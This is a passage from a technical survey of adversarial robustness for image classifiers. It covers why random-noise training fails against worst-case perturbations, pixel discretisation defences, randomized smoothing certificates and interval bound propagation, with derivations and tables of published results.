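6. **Different kinds of attack.** BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. A transfer attack, a query attack and a plain random search can reveal that the gradients are misleading. If any of them beats the white-box attack, the white-box attack needs work.
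7. **Scoring on new draws.** The tester should classify each finished adversarial image many times and report the average accuracy, or set a rule in advance such as ten misclassifications out of ten. Counting a single misclassification favours the attacker, while stopping the attack at the first one favours the defence.
8. **An adversarially trained baseline.** It should have the same architecture, data and budget, and face an equally well-informed attacker.

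## Why random perturbation does not prepare a classifier for the worst case

Adaptive attacks have defeated many randomised defences, but they don't explain why training on random draws gives so little protection in the first place. The argument for interval sampling looks sound:

1. The attacker can only choose points inside the box.
2. Training on random draws covers the box.
3. The trained classifier is therefore right everywhere in the box.

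The perturbation budget guarantees the first step, but the random draws must also cover the box, which is easy with two features and infeasible with hundreds. In the earlier two-feature example, the mislabelled region filled 1/64 of the box, so 200 random draws would hit it at least once about 96% of the time, and training could then correct the mistake. A box with 784 features has $2^{784}$ corners, or about $10^{236}$, and FGSM moves the input directly to one of them.

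### The linear case

Take a linear classifier for MNIST-sized images. Each of its 784 weights is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the worst perturbation, every feature moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the score shifts by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.1 \times 784 \times 0.01 = 0.784 .$$

A random draw from the same box moves each feature by $u_i \sim U(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, which has mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon^2/3$. The draws are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the shift is

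$$\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}} = 0.01 \times 28 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.016 .$$

The random shift is small because the harmful and helpful changes mostly cancel. If an image is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of 0.2, that margin is over twelve standard deviations of the random shift. The chance that a draw crosses the boundary is less than 1 in $10^{33}$, so in practice training will never include such a draw. The attacker can cross the boundary with about a quarter of the budget.

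With $d$ weights of equal size $w$, the worst shift is $\varepsilon w d$ and the standard deviation of the random shift is $\varepsilon w \sqrt{d/3}$. Their ratio is

$$\frac{\varepsilon w d}{\varepsilon w \sqrt{d/3}} = \sqrt{3d} .$$

If a linear classifier gives all n input features weights of equal magnitude, the worst-case perturbation changes its score by √(3n) times the standard deviation of the change caused by independent uniform noise with the same per-feature limit. This ratio is about 48 for MNIST, 96 for CIFAR-10, and 672 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph. It is smaller if a few features have most of the total weight.

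Random noise also barely changes the training loss. At a margin of 0.2, the logistic loss is 0.598. Averaging over random draws raises it by about 0.00003, while the worst point in the box raises it to 1.03. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly noted that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score and in many cases makes an example easier. Adversarial training of a logistic regression, by contrast, amounts to subtracting $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ from every example's margin before computing the loss. In their MNIST experiment, noise training barely helped, but adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM to 17.9%, though this network had trained on the same attack.

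More draws would help if they ruled out every classifier with a boundary close to the data. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) worked out how many that would take. They add $N$ random points at a straight-line distance $r$ from the training examples, then look for the worst linear classifier that still labels all the points correctly. With 99% probability, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example is at most

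$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(100N)}{d}} .$$

With 784 features and a million draws, this comes to $0.22r$. Guaranteeing half of $r$ would take more than $10^{40}$ draws. The result limits what the draws can guarantee, but training may well find a better classifier than the worst one that fits. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) finds a similar problem when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. The number of samples needed to cover the surface depends only on its dimension, but the number needed to cover the space around it also depends on the number of input features.

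### Stable under noise, open to attack

Much the same gap appears in neural networks, which aren't linear, if the decision boundary is fairly flat near the image. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that random noise must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest successful perturbation before it changes the label, both for linear classifiers and for curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. In the example above, the boundary is 0.71 away, so random noise would need a length of about 20 to cross it. A typical draw from the box has a length of 1.6, which is more than twice the distance to the boundary but far too short in a random direction.

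An attacker needs little control to do better than random noise. An attacker who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can fool the classifier with a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest one that works.

The linear example is not a literal model of a network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are significantly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, contrary to the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. Random draws therefore tend to sample the directions in which the network is closest to linear. The boundary could still be fairly flat, which is all that Fawzi and colleagues need.

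The most complete account comes from a group that includes the mathematician Desmond Higham. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, start with a point at distance $a$ from a flat boundary and draw random points from a ball of radius $R$ around it. The chance that a draw crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2} .$$

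For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a ball with a radius five times the distance to the decision boundary, the probability that a perturbation drawn at random from the ball crosses the boundary is less than 1 in $10^{27}$. A classifier can provably have high accuracy and make almost no errors under random noise, yet be vulnerable to small attacks on almost every input. The analysis extends to more general data and to curved boundaries.

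Interval sampling differs from sampling in a ball of fixed radius, because the corners of a box with fixed sides get further from its centre as features are added. The chance of crossing a boundary at a fixed straight-line distance therefore need not fall to zero. But the component of the noise towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, whatever the number of features. If the classifier gives all $d$ features equal weight, an attacker can move the input by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in that direction, which is $\sqrt{3d}$ times the standard deviation.

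Sutton and colleagues also describe a case where noise does expose the weakness. If the two classes touch, the chance that noise changes the label stays well above zero however many dimensions there are. A gap between the classes is normally a good sign, but it also keeps random tests from revealing the vulnerability.

They searched for a successful attack on each image and, where they found one, tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to two, five or ten times the attack's length. An image counts as failing under noise if even one of the 2,000 changes the label. The figures are medians over two-class tasks, except those for ImageNet.

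| Test images | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | German traffic signs | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% | 70.8% |
| Open to attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% |
| Of these, fail under noise up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | about 0% |
| Up to 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | about 0% |
| Up to 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% |

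The success rate per draw is much lower than these figures suggest. For one photograph of a cat, noise at ten times the attack's length succeeded on 83 of the 2,000 draws.

The 40.57% for CIFAR-10 is still far higher than a flat boundary would produce at the distance the attack found. The attack searched along a single gradient direction, so the nearest boundary was probably closer than that distance, and the boundary's curvature may also raise the rate. The theory therefore explains the general pattern better than the exact rates.

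### What a grid changes

Redrawing pixels from fixed cells might seem to avoid the problem, because it erases most small changes. With $k = 5$ cells, suppose an attacker raises every value from 0 to 255 by 8, stopping at 255. Only 32 of the 256 values enter a new cell: 44–51, 95–102, 146–153 and 197–204. But the average redrawn value for each of these rises by about 51 levels, so the mean shift over all 256 values is

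$$\frac{32 \times 51}{256} \approx 6.4 .$$

Without the grid, the mean shift would be just under 8 levels. Cell width has little effect on the shift, because with wider cells fewer values cross an edge but each one that does moves further. The grid still reduces the shift because values in the top cell have no higher cell to move into. With $k$ cells, the mean shift is about $8(k-1)/k$, so even three cells leave a shift of about 5.3 levels.

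For the same linear classifier, if the pixel values are evenly spread, an attack with a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.25 without the grid and 0.20 with it. With the grid, the whole shift comes from an average of 98 of the 784 pixels, and the attacker can leave the others unchanged. The standard deviation of the noise from redrawing is again 0.016, because a cell of 51 levels is as wide as the interval ±0.1. The attack's shift with the grid is about twelve times as large.

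This calculation assumes that many pixels lie near cell edges. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which discretisation succeeds because pixels lie far from those edges. In its model, every pixel starts at one of a few true values, which are at least $\Gamma$ apart, and then moves by no more than $\Gamma/8$. The defender estimates the true values from the most common pixels in the training data and rounds every pixel to the nearest estimate. If each estimate is within $\nu$ of the true value and $\Gamma > 16\nu$, an attacker with a budget of up to $5\nu$ can't change which estimate a pixel is rounded to. The classifier then only has to tolerate errors of up to $\nu$ in the estimates.

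MNIST comes close to this ideal because its pixels are mostly black or white. Chen and colleagues listed the levels that each pixel could reach within the budget and checked the classifier on every combination. With two levels and a budget of 0.1, they proved that 96.43% of test images were safe from any attack, apparently for an adversarially trained network. At 0.2 the figure was 24.96%, mostly because 74% of the images had too many combinations to check.

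Rounding also helped ordinary MNIST networks. Retraining on the rounded images raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 80.91% at a budget of 0.3. The same treatment was less effective on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy under attack was 41.41% at a budget of only 0.1 and clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 86.44%.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues attacked the rounding with BPDA. They retrained each network on rounded images and used a smaller budget against the ordinarily trained ones:

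| Levels per colour channel | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked at 2/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% | 78.35% | 38.32% |
| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% | 87.65% | 47.18% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |

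Rounding to two levels gives an ordinarily trained network real protection, but only against attacks with a quarter of the usual budget, and it lowers clean accuracy by nearly 15 points. An adversarially trained network without rounding is about as accurate under an attack four times as large. Adding rounding to that network gains less than two points at best.

Choosing the levels to fit the data didn't solve the problem. With 300 colours taken from the training images, an ordinarily trained network reached 94.4% accuracy on clean images and 20.5% under attack. CIFAR-10's colours don't form separate clusters, so any set of levels either discards a lot of detail or leaves many pixels near a boundary between levels. In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels can change level, while the median CIFAR-10 image, with 300 colours, can turn into roughly $300^{276}$ different discretised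 images. ALAT's results for different values of $k$ show the same trade-off between detail and protection.

### Would wider intervals help?

Widening the intervals is not a practical fix in the linear example. They would have to be ±1.6 wide for the attack's shift of 0.784 to equal three standard deviations of the noise, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

Wide intervals make individual pixels nearly useless. At ±0.5, the intervals around a black pixel and a white pixel just touch, so a single draw can still tell them apart. At ±1, the width of the noise that Ho and colleagues compared with ALAT, the intervals around two greys 0.1 apart overlap by 95%. A classifier can recover some of this information by combining many pixels, so accuracy falls gradually as the intervals widen.

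Widening the noise has some theoretical support. Rajput and colleagues found that a linear classifier can tolerate noise vectors much longer than the largest achievable margin. If the noise is well chosen, on the order of $d^2$ draws per training example guarantee a constant fraction of that margin, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $d^2$ is about 9.4 million, which is far fewer than an exponential number of draws but still far more than normal training uses. If the noise is longer than some multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ times the margin, the noisy classes overlap and no linear classifier can separate them.

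The classifier must also make almost no mistakes on the noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the fact that a linear classifier with an error rate of $\mu$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has its nearest error at a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) .$$

If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original, although a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away. Experiments have found that real networks roughly follow the same relationship between error rate and distance. A corner of the usual 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image is 1.74 away. To have no errors within that distance, a linear classifier could mislabel only about seven in a million noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.4$.

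Real networks are far from this. Ford and colleagues trained one on images with added noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, and it correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Noise training moved the nearest errors further away, but adversarial training moved them further still.

Sutton and colleagues tested wide intervals directly, adding fresh uniform noise to each CIFAR-10 image during training. These are averages of their test results over nine two-class tasks:

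| Training noise | Clean accuracy | Open to attack | Average length of the smallest attack found ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| ±0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| ±0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| ±1.0 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

The attack could change an image by up to 5 in straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance, ten times a common budget, so the last column is more informative than the share open to attack. Narrow noise made the networks easier to fool. With the widest noise, successful attacks changed images slightly more than with no noise, but clean accuracy fell by about nine points. Sutton and colleagues point out that even this small gain may be partly misleading. The images nearest the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network tends to get them wrong anyway, which removes them from the average.

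Dziedzic and Krishnan describe a related problem with noise added at test time. The noise has to be strong enough to counteract the attacker's change but weak enough that the classifier can still recognise the image. An attacker can make the change slightly larger, and the defender then needs stronger noise, which reduces accuracy further.

The strongest evidence in favour of noise comes from *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), which used a controlled but highly non-linear visual task with practically unlimited training data. Restricting attacks to realistic images reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were on images close to the true boundary between the classes, which people also find difficult. A shortage of data may explain part of the failure on real photographs. Ford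 and colleagues found a large gap between training and test accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation. Wide noise is more useful when the system takes a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of an input, because the vote can support a proof of robustness.

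## Guarantees from voting over many random draws

When a system takes a vote over many random draws, an attacker has to change the majority label. The developer can calculate a size and prove that no smaller change to the input will do this.

### Voting over a box

Voting over random draws began as a defence without a proof. Cao and Gong (2017) proposed region-based classification in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. The system draws 1,000 points uniformly from a box extending $r$ on each side of the input, runs an ordinary network on each point and returns the majority label. To choose $r$, the developer increases it in steps of 0.01 until the vote becomes less accurate than the network alone on held-out clean images, then goes back one step. This gave $r = 0.3$ on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy unchanged at 99.4% and 90.1%.

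Voting works well against attacks that make the smallest possible change. These attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so most of the box around the adversarial image is still on the correct side. A Carlini–Wagner attack aimed at chosen wrong labels always fooled the network alone but fooled the vote only 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

Cruder attacks did better because they overshoot the boundary. FGSM, allowed to try every wrong label, fooled the vote on all 100 CIFAR-10 test images with an average change of only about 2/255. A Carlini–Wagner attack set to overshoot also reached 100% success, but needed about 70% more distortion on MNIST and twice as much on CIFAR-10.

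He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, then designed OptMargin, an attack meant to defeat the vote. It looks for the smallest change to an image that fools 20 copies of the network at once. One copy receives the changed image itself, and the other 19 receive it shifted by random vectors, much as in EOT, except that the vectors are drawn once and then kept fixed. A vote of 100 draws kept 95% accuracy on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10 under an ordinary low-confidence attack, but only 1% and 5% under OptMargin. OptMargin's changes were about twice as large as the ordinary attack's on MNIST and a little over a third larger on CIFAR-10.

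In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) also defeated region-based classification and two other randomised defences, using BPDA and EOT. With more randomness, their attacks needed more steps or larger changes, but still succeeded.

### What a shifted box can lose

A vote over a box does have some guaranteed protection, though much less than the early tests suggested. Suppose the system adds noise from $U(-\lambda, \lambda)$ to each feature, and the network gives the correct label on a share $p$ of the box around $x$, with $p > \tfrac12$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input shifts the whole box. The old and new boxes overlap in a region whose side for feature $i$ is $2\lambda - |\delta_i|$, so the share of the old box that drops out is

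$$1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\right) \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda} .$$

Points in the overlap keep their labels. In the worst case, every point that drops out had the correct label and every point that replaces it has the same wrong one. The correct label's share of the vote then falls by at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$, and it still has a majority if

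$$\|\delta\|_1 < 2\lambda\left(p - \tfrac12\right) .$$

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived this result in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states it in the form above. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the limit is 0.49. An attacker could change one pixel by almost half the brightness range, or 48 pixels by 0.01 each, and the majority label would provably stay the same. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the attack method, so the guarantee holds against any attack within this limit.

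According to *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), uniform noise is the best additive noise for $\ell_1$ certificates. But the limit cannot exceed $\lambda$, which Lee and colleagues consider inadequate. Certifying the $\ell_1$ budget of 12 that Scionis and colleagues tested would require noise extending more than 12 times the brightness range in each direction.

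### Why this fails for the ℓ∞ box

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move every feature at once. On MNIST, with $d = 784$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the old and new boxes share only

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.1}{2 \times 0.5}\right)^{784} = 0.9^{784} \approx 10^{-36}$$

of their volume. Almost every draw around the attacked image therefore lands outside the original box, and the original vote provides no evidence about the labels there. Even a unanimous correct vote is compatible with an almost unanimous wrong one after the attack.

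Lee and colleagues give the exact $\ell_\infty$ limit as $2\lambda\big(1 - (1.5 - p)^{1/d}\big)$. For $p = 0.99$ this is 0.00086, about a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Certifying $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would require noise of about ±57 on pixel values that range from 0 to 1, even if the vote were unanimous.

An attacker may not be able to fool the network with a change as small as these figures suggest. The calculation uses only $p$, so it must allow for any network with that value of $p$, however contrived. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves the limit on uniform noise with a classifier that gives one label to the part of the old box outside the overlap and another to the part of the new box outside it. A trained network is unlikely to behave like that, but we can't rule it out from the vote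 alone.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap much more than they would with bounded noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method, which they call randomised smoothing, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature and returns the label that the network is most likely to give the noisy input.

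Suppose again that the correct label has probability $p$. For a given change $\delta$, the worst possible network has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Since a share $p$ of the noise is on the correct side, that boundary must be $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the input. The attack moves the input $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations closer, so the correct label keeps a probability of at least

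$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) .$$

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to calculate the distance to a linear classifier's nearest error. Here it holds for the vote of any network, however curved its decision boundaries are.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.326 \approx 0.58$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest $\ell_\infty$ box inside this ball has a half-width of $0.58/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0105$, or about 2.7/255. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation and the same $p$ would guarantee a half-width of only about 0.05/255.

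The usual budget of 8/255 is much harder to certify, because the corners of that box are 1.74 away from the original input. To certify that distance with $\sigma = 0.25$, the network can mislabel no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. With $\sigma = 1$, it can mislabel up to 4%, but that much noise hides a lot of the image. In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

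Changing the noise distribution won't solve this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ guarantee for every possible network needs a variance that grows in proportion to the number of features, so dividing the Gaussian radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is close to the best possible. They conclude that the noise will drown out the image as the number of features grows.

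That conclusion may be too pessimistic for higher-resolution photographs of the same scene. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the noise in them partly cancels. If an image with four times the width and height tolerates four times the noise, the $\ell_\infty$ radius only stays the same. A proof that uses the network's own weights isn't bound by this limit.

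### Adding noise before rounding

The ALAT grid has sharp edges, and a pixel that crosses one always changes cell. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, blur the edges by adding noise before they round. Their method needs no retraining:

1. Sample 100 pixels from the image, add Gaussian noise to them, and choose a few well-separated values as centres. For ImageNet they used five colours.
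2. Add Gaussian noise to every pixel in the image.
3. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest centre.
4. Give the result to an ordinary pre-trained classifier.

Suppose a greyscale image has centres at 64 and 192, and the noise has a standard deviation of 32. An attacker raises a pixel from 124 to 132, past the midpoint. Its rounded value would jump from 64 to 192 without noise, but with noise the chance of getting 192 only rises from 45% to 55%.

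To bound the effect on the classifier, Zhang and Liang use the KL divergence $D$ between the processed clean image and the processed attacked image. $D$ is zero if the two have the same distribution, and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Let $m$ be the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. An attack can lower $m$ by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, so the majority label is safe if

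$$D < \frac{m^2}{2} .$$

For Gaussian noise without rounding, $D$ can be as large as $d\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Since $m$ is at most 1, this bound can give a guarantee only if $\varepsilon < \sigma/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels and noise of 32 brightness levels, $\varepsilon$ must be less than 0.06 of a level. Rounding discards some of the difference between the two images. On ImageNet, it reduced the bound on $D$ to about a third of its value without rounding, but the certificates still covered only changes smaller than 0.1 of a level.

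The method did much better in tests than in proofs. These are accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet photographs under PGD:

| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits per channel | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Randomised discretisation | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Noise clearly matters, and rounding adds to its effect as the budget grows. Choosing the centres from each image also helped. When eight fixed colours replaced these centres, a differentiable version of the defence fell from 30.5% to 15.9% at 4/255, which suggests that fixed grids like ALAT's may also be weaker.

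The attack was strong for its time. It computed gradients through a smooth version of the rounding and averaged 100 of them per step. But it took only ten steps, while Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand to break a randomised defence properly. Accuracy under a stronger attack could therefore be well below 29.4%.

### How many draws a proof takes

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the system estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the most likely label and then 100,000 new ones to count how often that label appears. They compute a lower bound on $p$ from the count, with 99.9% confidence, and put it into the radius formula. If the bound is one half or less, the system abstains.

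The number of draws limits the radius even when every noisy copy gets the correct label. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9% confidence, the largest radii on CIFAR-10 are:

| Draws, all correct | Largest ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 1.7/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 2.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |

Taking ten times as many draws adds less than one brightness level in the last row. In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 draws on a single graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Recent papers often use fewer draws; *RRISE* (2026), for instance, runs its standard smoothing baseline with between 500 and 10,000.

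*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by approximating the network with a linear function near each image and sampling from the resulting distribution of outputs. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Its confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite sample but not the error from the linear approximation, so I wouldn't treat its certificates as equivalent to those that come from running the network itself.

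### A safe vote can contain many wrong answers

The guarantee is for the majority label, and a single draw can be much less reliable. Take $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$ again, and an attack with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5. This is inside the certified radius of 0.58, so the majority is still correct. But in the worst case, the correct label's share has fallen from 99% to

$$\Phi(2.326 - 2) \approx 63\% .$$

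A system that classifies one noisy copy could therefore be wrong 37% of the time under an attack that provably can't change the majority vote. ALAT classifies a single redrawn copy, so even a proof about its majority label wouldn't apply to its individual predictions. A network that trains on noise and then classifies clean inputs also lacks this kind of guarantee.

Small votes also lead to more abstentions. The prediction rule used by Cohen and colleagues abstains when the counts for the top two labels are too close, and they note that an attacker can exploit this. With two classes and a true share of 63% for the top label, a vote of 100 draws at their usual confidence level would abstain about 78% of the time, while a vote of 1,000 draws would almost always answer. On clean ImageNet photographs, they saw abstention rates of 12% with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

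### Certified accuracies so far

Smoothing made certificates practical for large networks. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 covers an $\ell_\infty$ box that lets each pixel value change by only about a third of a brightness level.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports a baseline for ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 draws, smoothing certified 39.17% of the test images at a radius of 0.5, and 23.95% of a newer set of about 2,000 similar images. Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one image, so the rate can fall sharply on a different set of images.

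For comparison, the $\ell_2$-trained network that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 77.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. The networks differ, and certified accuracy can understate robustness while accuracy under attack can overstate it. Still, a developer who wants a proof of robustness currently gives up a lot of measured accuracy.

The same problem affects tests on network traffic. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 59.4% to 81.7% with 200 draws, and robustness of 91.4% to 100% under transfer attacks. It attributes the gap to the small number of draws. But the attacks came from a different kind of model, so they may have been weak, which would also produce a gap.

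The underlying network has to recognise noisy images, so training on random noise helps here. Cohen and colleagues train with the same Gaussian noise they use for voting. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training.

Another way to handle the noise is to remove it from each copy before classification, usually with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to clean up noisy pictures. The proof still applies because it treats the denoiser and the classifier as one network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors and reports the best certified $\ell_2$ accuracies up to that point on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising to each image and improves both clean and certified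 accuracy on ImageNet.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also lets the amount of noise vary between inputs. This could suit images that tolerate different amounts, but the proof must then cover an attacker who changes the noise level as well as the vote.

All these certificates have a small chance of being wrong because they are based on random samples. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic alternative, puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses. A developer can lower the rate only by taking more draws for every input.

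## Carrying whole intervals through the network

Interval propagation passes the whole input box through the network and computes a range for every output. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no attack within the box can succeed. The method uses no random draws, so its guarantee doesn't have the small chance of error that comes with a vote over sampled inputs.

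Betancourt and Muhanna (2021), in *Interval Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Safety Applications*, stress that an interval is not a uniform distribution. Interval sampling gives every value in the interval the same chance of being drawn, whereas interval propagation assumes only that the value lies between the two ends. Its output range is therefore valid however the value was chosen, including by an attacker.

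### From an input box to a proof

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made the method practical for training image classifiers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes each interval by its centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

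where $|W|$ is $W$ with the minus signs removed. The most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$ gives the exact range of its output. The next layer starts from that range.

The two-feature classifier from earlier has the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.15$, which is 0.25 at the input $(0.5,\ 0.6)$. This is the centre of the score's interval. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the half-width is $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so the score lies in $[-0.05,\ 0.55]$. The lower end is the score at the corner that FGSM found. With $\varepsilon = 0.08$, the interval is $[0.01,\ 0.49]$, which is entirely positive and so proves that no attack of that size works.

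For a single linear layer, $|W|r$ is exactly the worst-case shift, $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which random draws almost never approach. Interval propagation finds this shift without a search and takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

With more than two classes, the proof needs a positive lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. Gowal and colleagues tighten this bound by combining the subtraction with the last layer before propagating intervals through it. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ lies in $[0, 1]$, the correct class scores $3h + 0.5$ and a rival scores $2h$. Bounding the scores separately gives a worst margin of $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$. Subtracting first gives $h + 0.5$, which is never below 0.5.

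A deployed system receives only an input that may already have been attacked. If the label is constant throughout the box around that input, the original input gets the same label, because it lies in the same box. This does not establish that the label is correct.

### Why the bounds are loose

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for one linear layer but often not for several layers. Take two features that both lie in $[0.4,\ 0.6]$ and a network with the margin

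$$m = 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

1. Both differences, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, lie in $[-0.2,\ 0.2]$.
2. After the ReLU, each lies in $[0,\ 0.2]$.
3. Subtracting both from 0.3 gives a margin in $[-0.1,\ 0.3]$.

The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails even though every point in the box is safe. The two differences can't both be positive, so at most one ReLU is above zero and the true minimum is 0.1. Betancourt and Muhanna call this problem interval dependency. It arises when the same variable appears more than once and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as if it could vary independently.

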